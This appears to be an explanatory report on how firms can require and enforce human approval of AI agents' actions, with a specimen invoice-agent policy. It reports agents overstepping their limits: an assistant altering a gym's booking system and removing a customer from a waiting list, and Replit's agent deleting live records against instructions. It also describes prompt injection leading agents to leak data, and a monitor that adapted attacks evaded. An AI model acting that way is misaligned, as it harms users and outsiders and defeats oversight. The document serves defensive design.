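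Trading orders are easier to check than much of what agents do, because a capital limit is a number, while "don't send this client anything embarrassing" requires judgement. The SEC's approach therefore works well for payments and bulk deletions, but less well for emails.

### What a standing approval needs

To trace a payment back to a person's standing approval, an auditor needs to find five things:

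- **A named owner.** Adler must have the authority to approve each payment in the class individually.
- **Stated limits.** These should cover the details that determine what each action does, such as the suppliers, their account numbers and the amount. They also need a total as well as a limit per payment.
- **An expiry date.** Suppliers change and people leave. An approval that runs until the end of March makes someone look again in April.
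- **A version.** The record must identify the exact rule that was in force when the payment ran.
- **A review.** Someone other than the agent's own team should regularly check a sample of what the rule allowed, and ask what it could allow that nobody wants.

When a supplier maintains the rule, it is easy to overlook which version was approved. Until version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, auto mode restricted which branches of a project an agent could push code to. Since then it has allowed pushes to almost any branch by default, except those whose names suggest that their code goes live. A manager who approved auto mode before that change approved fewer permissions than agents had afterward.

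The second condition is hard to meet when a model judges each action. The manager can read the written policy but can't list the actions the model will allow, and the model may classify the same action differently tomorrow. The manager has decided to accept the risk of using the classifier, and that decision is worth recording. But it is weaker than Adler's approval of payments to twelve suppliers, because nobody can say beforehand exactly what it covers. A firm can combine the two by having an owner approve fixed limits and letting the model block further actions within them.

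### A signed mandate for a shopping agent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a useful test of these conditions. It lets a shopper sign a digital "mandate" that a seller and a payment company can check. In the first version, a shopper who is present approves a single action by signing a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later gives standing approval by signing an intent mandate.

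Suppose Maya wants two concert tickets for up to $150 each. On Monday she signs an intent mandate that expires on Friday. The tickets go on sale on Wednesday night while she is asleep, and the agent buys two for $140 each. Her signature links the mandate to her key and covers the expiry. Tests by Kodathala and colleagues showed that nobody can alter the terms without being detected.

The limits are less certain. The first version had separate fields for sellers, products and expiry, but it left the price limit to a plain-language description that the agent wrote and the shopper confirmed. Software can compare $140 with a number in a field more easily than it can check a purchase against "good seats at a fair price", and if the agent misunderstood Maya, its description may contain the same mistake. Anyone who relies on these mandates should check whether their version has a price limit that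 the payment system can enforce.

Signing a mandate also can't replace reviewing what the agent buys. If the agent buys two seats behind a pillar, the purchase is within the mandate, and Maya will find out when she looks at the tickets. She approved the terms of the purchase but never chose those seats. Most people would consider that good enough for concert tickets. A company that signed a similar mandate for its purchasing agent would need someone to check the agent's purchases before renewing the mandate.

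### Two separate tests

A rule can do well at preventing harm but fail to make anyone answerable, or the reverse.

| Requirement | Can an automatic rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Stop actions above a set limit before they run | Yes, and at high speed only a rule can |
| Show that someone approved this class of actions | Yes, if it carries out a standing approval with an owner, limits, expiry, version and review |
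| Show that a person decided on this particular action | No |
| Keep a decision outside the GDPR's Article 22 through human involvement | No, because a person has to make a real contribution to the decision |
| Let people oversee a high-risk system under Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Only in part, because people must still be able to understand the system and step in |

A firm that needs both prevention and a person's decision can run the rule first and send Adler only the payments that pass it and still need a decision. The approval record should then have separate entries for the version of the rule that the payment passed and for Adler's decision.

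## How should sensitive actions be defined before deployment?

Somebody has to write down which payments need a person's decision before a rule can send only those payments to Adler. Otherwise, the agent decides which ones qualify while it is trying to finish a task, or somebody who already knows how things turned out decides afterward.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Even if the user had told the assistant to ask before doing anything "sensitive", it would have had to decide what counted as sensitive, and it might have treated the waiting list as a detail of the booking.

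Commenting on the case, Australia's government cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), listed ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things that make unsafe or unexpected actions more likely. ASD and partner agencies had already published guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the news site CyberScoop, that guidance makes system designers, not the agent, responsible for deciding which actions need a person's sign-off.

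Deciding afterward which actions were sensitive is no better. Suppose the agent pays $9,000 to a supplier that turns out to be fake. The finance director may say the payment was obviously sensitive and blame the clerk who let the agent make it, although nobody would have called a genuine $9,000 payment sensitive. A firm can also claim that every unapproved action was routine. An auditor can't test the claim that "a person approves every sensitive action" unless the firm wrote down beforehand what counted as sensitive.

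*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of agents that run on small AI models, sorts tool calls into four risk tiers. The researchers fixed the boundaries between tiers before the final tests and didn't adjust them to improve the agents' results. A manager who has promised savings from an agent has at least as much reason as a researcher to change a boundary later.

The line between sensitive and other actions also needs to be enforced by software that the agent can't override. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* uses the database deletion by Replit's agent in July 2025 as an example. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change the code, but it ran a command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The ban existed only in the instructions, and the agent had a login that worked on the live database.

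### What makes an action sensitive

Most published criteria include irreversibility. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve even a routine email confirming receipt of an invoice. IMDA adds that a change can be hard to reverse because it creates obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. A firm that deletes an order from its own system may still owe the money.

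The size of an action therefore matters as well. For a payment, size means the amount. For other actions, it may be the number of records, people or systems a mistake could affect, which engineers call the blast radius.

Confidential data makes an action more sensitive mainly when the data might reach someone who shouldn't have it. An agent that reads a customer's address to answer that customer is doing routine work, but one that emails the whole customer list outside the firm is taking a sensitive action. IMDA also warns that agents with persistent memory can carry sensitive data from one session into the next.

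The list should include effects on outsiders as a separate item because a firm can easily leave them out when it estimates the loss. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, for example, had never agreed to let the assistant do anything.

Novelty is a useful warning sign, so a firm might want approval for the first payment to a supplier but not the twentieth. A thief could get past that check by first sending a small, plausible invoice, so the firm also needs approval whenever a supplier's bank details change.

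Lack of authority is different because approval may not fix it. Adler's approval does not authorize a payment above Adler's own limit. In the UT Austin lecture, a policy check comes before the approval step, so software rejects requests the agent has no right to make, and they never reach a human approver.

Some products also use the agent's own confidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes three kinds of trigger in current systems: user-written rules, risk estimates above a threshold, and requests for help when the agent's confidence is low. Low confidence is a good reason for an agent to ask what its user meant, but it can't define sensitivity because an agent that is confidently wrong would never ask.

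### Two published schemes

Amazon Web Services recommends three tiers of human oversight in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Thareja and colleagues describe the narrower policy of Pegasus AI Studio, a platform for scientific computing.

| | AWS | Pegasus AI Studio |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the treatment | Impact and reversibility | Where the agent writes, and whether it submits a job to run |
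| Runs freely | Low-risk, reversible actions | Reading, and edits in the user's workflow and data folders |
| Runs, and the operator is told | Medium-risk actions | No separate tier |
| Waits for a person | High-risk or irreversible actions | Writes elsewhere in the user's home folder, and every job submission |

The AWS scheme can fit almost any agent, but each firm has to decide what "medium-risk" means. Actions in the middle tier are reviewed after they happen, so this tier works only if the operator reads the notice and can respond before the effects become permanent. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every action must pass through, which is better than leaving them in a policy document.

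Software can apply the Pegasus policy without estimating risk, because it only has to check where a file is and whether the agent is submitting a job. Thareja and colleagues learned from using the system that an agent should always need approval to write outside the project folders. It could otherwise edit its own configuration and change what it needs permission for. Job submissions also require approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

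This simple definition requires approval for a two-minute test job but might not require it for an edit that spoils the only copy of a dataset. Thareja and colleagues want evidence that agents can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without correction before letting them do so unattended. Their system records what happens after each failed run partly to gather this evidence.

Dayos, a company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person can realistically review the action. Neither scheme directly includes the last criterion. The agent handles 60% of requests itself, with biweekly audits, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

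Barring the agent from some actions is sensible, but reversibility is easy to misjudge. Dayos lists password resets in its lowest tier as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset will lock the impostor out but won't recover whatever they copied.

### When approval is worth its cost

A calculation helps with the cases in between. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the share of that loss the firm could recover later. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review and the delay.

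Without approval, the expected lasting loss per action is p × (1 − r) × L. With approval, the reviewer stops a share d of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × L, but the firm pays c every time. Prior approval therefore pays when

p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

Here are two invented cases, using the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study as d:

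| | Bank transfer | File edit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if wrong (L) | $200,000 | $500 |
| Chance of error (p) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share recoverable (r) | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Chance the reviewer catches it (d) | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Value of approval | $24.48 | About 3 cents |

If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the firm could spend up to 24 minutes checking the transfer. The file edit would justify about two seconds, which isn't long enough to read it.

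Suppose the firm asks for approval of file edits anyway, and the extra prompts cut d to 0.05, roughly the rate in Anthropic's study after 50 or more prompts. Approval of the transfer is then worth only $9, a loss of $15.48 per transfer. Each file-edit approval is worth little more than a cent, so the firm would need more than 1,200 of them to make up for the loss on one transfer, even if the reviewer's time were free.

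The cost c should include the cost of wrong refusals. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision, or about 64 cents at $60 an hour. They also refused 12.5% of the legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal took $20 to sort out, that would add an average of about $2.50 to each review, about four times the cost of the reviewer's time.

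The probability p is the hardest number to estimate. A firm with 1,000 past transfers and no errors can't conclude that p is zero, because a true rate of 0.003 could produce the same record. At that rate, approval would be worth about $73 instead of $24. An attacker who learns which payments nobody checks can also raise p. If an automatic rule has already blocked most of the wrong transfers, p should be the chance of error among the transfers that remain.

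The value of d comes from one study of coding commands, and a finance manager with a clear request may do much better. If the firm's own tests showed that Adler caught 60% of wrong transfers, approval of the $200,000 transfer would be worth $108. Improving the information Adler sees could therefore be worth more than asking Adler to approve more actions.

Other researchers have built fuller models of when an agent should ask. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) also separates the value of asking from its burden. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models where to place confirmations in a long task so that users lose the least time. In a test with 48 people, confirmations during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Because the model is designed to save time, it suits mistakes that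 a user can repair. A firm would still need a separate rule for irreversible mistakes.

Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a firm couldn't survive. Suppose an irreversible deletion has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would cost $5 million and close the business. Under the formula, approval is worth 68 cents, less than the cost of one minute of the reviewer's time. The owners would hardly accept the risk on that basis, but a reviewer who misses most errors wouldn't protect them much either.

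*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that later detection and reversal can't be enough for harm that is both irreversible and beyond what the firm is willing to risk. The agent must either lack permission for the action or hand it to a separate process with its own authorization and no agent. Designers can work this out before they write any code.

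A legal duty to obtain approval also overrides the calculation. A deployer that must by law have two people confirm a biometric match can't skip the second confirmation just because it is expected to save only $3.

### Twelve payments of $9,000

A limit on each action does not cap the total. If the invoice agent needs approval only for payments over $10,000, it can make twelve payments of $9,000 and send out $108,000 without approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the limit, because a supplier, honest or not, may have split the bill.

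*SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, describes how individually valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing. Some payment designs leave this problem to other software. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, a 50-cent budget is a ceiling written into one token, and the program that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has already spent.

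The remedy is a cumulative limit. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, checks each payment against a maximum amount and against the agent's totals over the past day, week and month. The totals include money that the agent has reserved but not yet spent, so several simultaneous requests can't all be approved against the same remaining budget.

With a limit of $25,000 to any one supplier over seven days, the third $9,000 payment would need approval. The seven days should be a moving window. If the count restarted each Monday, the agent could pay close to $25,000 on Sunday night and the same again a few hours later, all without approval.

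Agents can still spend more than a cumulative limit was meant to allow. *AESP* lets a payment through if any one of the agent's policies permits it, so a forgotten emergency policy with a high limit could allow payments that a strict everyday policy would block. It also totals payments separately for each agent, so a firm with three invoice agents needs another limit on their combined payments.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) covers agents that delegate work to other agents. Each session starts with limits, including on irreversible effects and total blast radius. The system around the agents keeps the count, and an agent can only pass on a budget no larger than its own. Because these limits apply to one session, the firm would need a longer-running total to catch twelve payments spread across twelve sessions.

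### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

Some combinations have no quantity to add up. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent asks to send raw invoice rows to an auditor who should get only totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note has led the agent to copy the rows into the file, and a rule that checked only the tool and the recipient would allow the request.

The tasks in the study involved email, cloud documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Two-thirds of the forbidden requests broke the user's instruction only in combination with earlier steps.

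Volunteers with the full log approved 29 of 80 requests of that kind. Those who saw a statement of the combined consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", approved 22 of 80. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. The samples are too small to settle which display is better, but the results suggest that one sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

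Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that can block an action without asking a person. It records what the agent does and tracks where each file came from. A file made from several others inherits all their histories. Even a file that really contains only totals has the raw rows in its history, so the monitor must also check how the agent made it. The monitor compares the proposed action with the user's restriction and returns "allowed" or "violation", or it returns "unknown" when some of the history is missing.

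In tests on agents running two small AI models, hidden instructions led the agents to do something forbidden in 110 of 240 runs without the monitor. When the monitor blocked both violations and unknowns, this fell to 13. Harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240.

The monitor worked much better when it was given the user's own restriction. In a separate check, it caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps. Without the restriction, it caught only 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120 harmless actions. A general warning about "sensitive data" is therefore a poor substitute for a specific rule such as "the auditor receives totals only".

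The monitor also depended on complete records. With part of the record missing, it caught 51 of the 80 attacks, and blocking every unknown left only 76.7% of harmless tasks completed. When attacks were adapted to get past it, it caught only 60 of 80. The tests used 24 attack templates in simulated tasks. Agents in a working company may use many services that the monitor can't see.

### Vague categories and tools with many uses

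A category such as "high-risk actions" leaves readers to decide which actions it covers. Even terms that look specific can be too broad. The joint guidance from ASD and its partners calls for approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes its examples as "system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means data leaving the organisation's network, which happens whenever an agent searches the web. A firm that copied this term into its rules would have to require approval for every search or make unwritten exceptions.

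One tool can do many things, so listing tools by name is less precise than it seems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents choose tools, used keywords to sort 968 tools into three risk tiers and put 920 of them in the lowest. It put "run-code" in the middle tier and "python_exec", which presumably also runs code, in the highest. The scheme is a rough aid for research, and a firm that used a similar one to control agents might let a dangerous action through because of the tool's name.

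*Do I Need the Cloud?* instead assigns the tier to the whole tool call, including its arguments, so deleting records that match a narrow filter and deleting every record can fall into different tiers even when they use the same tool. Anthropic made a similar change to the classifier in Claude Code. Before the agent sends code to a repository, where a project keeps its files, the classifier now checks whether the repository is public, private or trusted. Publishing code could be a leak even if sending it to the team's private repository is routine.

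When a command's effects are hard to predict, software can sometimes run it before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which an AI model reviews the user's conversation, the command and a report of its effects. If the model blocks the command, the system rolls back the changes. Rollback could work well for files on a test machine, but it can't retrieve a sent email, so rules for external actions have to require a check of the recipients and attachments before anything is sent.

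*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that broad categories block safe actions, while narrow ones become hard to maintain. It seems best to start with a few categories and split one only when test results show that it mixes routine actions with dangerous ones.

### When no rule fits or nobody answers

No list will cover everything an agent tries. The same framework first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. This keeps the agent working, but a new tool could suddenly produce hundreds of requests. For a new agent, it is safer to refuse unlisted actions by default. The owner can then review the refused actions and decide whether each needs a rule.

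An unanswered request must not count as approval. The UT Austin lecture states this as a rule for programmers, and its example code stops the action, records why, and prepares a new request without running it. AWS recommends passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer or using a safe default, and monitoring the queue's length. The firm has to choose that default separately for each action, because it is usually safe to leave an invoice unpaid overnight but not to leave a thief's access active.

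### A specimen policy

A policy for the invoice agent can be short. The amounts below are invented.

**Invoice agent approval policy, version 1.0.** Owner: the finance director. In force from January 4 to March 31, 2027.

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | Runs and is logged |
| Pay a listed supplier, at the account on file, up to $10,000 per payment, $25,000 per supplier and $60,000 in total over any seven days | Runs under the owner's standing approval |
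| Make a payment that exceeds any of those limits | Finance manager approves the exact amount and account; above $50,000, the finance director must also approve |
| Pay a supplier for the first time, or after its bank details change | Finance manager calls the supplier on a number already on file, then approves as above |
| Email a supplier about its own invoice, without attachments | Sent after a ten-minute hold |
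| Send any other email outside the firm | Finance manager approves the exact recipients, text and attachments, after seeing which records the files came from |
| Delete the agent's own drafts | Runs; drafts stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Delete anything else, or change bank details, logs, permissions or this policy | The agent has no permission |
| Do anything not listed | Refused and reported to the owner |

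If two rows cover the same action, the stricter one applies. The limits apply to the combined payments of all the firm's agents. If the approver doesn't answer within four hours, the request goes to a named deputy with the same authority. If the deputy doesn't answer by the end of the next working day, the request expires and the action doesn't run.

The ban on changing logs is stricter than the joint guidance, which, according to TechInformed, would require a person's approval before an agent deletes logs or audit records. An invoice agent has no ordinary reason to delete a log, so there is little point in asking Adler to consider such a request.

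### Testing the policy before launch

The firm can first test the rules on past actions without executing any of them. Suppose it made 2,400 payments last quarter, and the policy would have sent 300 of them to Adler, or five a day over 60 working days. The test might also show that lowering the limit to $2,000 would have produced 1,500 requests, or 25 a day. The firm would then know about the extra workload before it tired anyone. It should count requests for each approver, because a department average could hide one person who receives nearly all of them.

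Replaying old payments is a limited test because the people who made them weren't looking for a way around a refusal. An agent might respond to a block by splitting the payment or trying another tool, so the firm should also run the agent itself in a realistic copy of its systems. IMDA recommends checking that the agent asks for approval when the policy requires it, and repeating such tests because an agent can behave differently on the same task.

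Next, the firm can plant violations:

- twelve payments of $9,000 to one supplier, some of them made through a second agent;
- a payment to a listed supplier with one digit of the account number changed;
- a harmless-looking attachment built from confidential records;
- a forbidden deletion through a tool that the policy doesn't name;
- a request sent while both the approver and the deputy are away.

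Each planted case tests whether the software stops the action or sends it to the right person. The firm can also estimate d from how often its own staff refuse the cases that reach them. Passing 50 planted cases is encouraging, but the policy's true failure rate on similar cases could still be about 6%.

The owner needs the authority to delay the launch if the tests go badly, and should give every later change a new version number, including changes the firm didn't make. IMDA suggests defining which events trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business or a new legal requirement. Small changes can have a lighter review than those that give the agent more freedom.

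*AESP* requires a person's authorization for any change that broadens an agent's permissions, with biometric confirmation in the strictest cases. The invoice policy could work similarly. Anyone on duty could lower the $10,000 limit at once if something looked wrong, but only the finance director could raise it, and only after the firm had rerun the replay and the planted cases.
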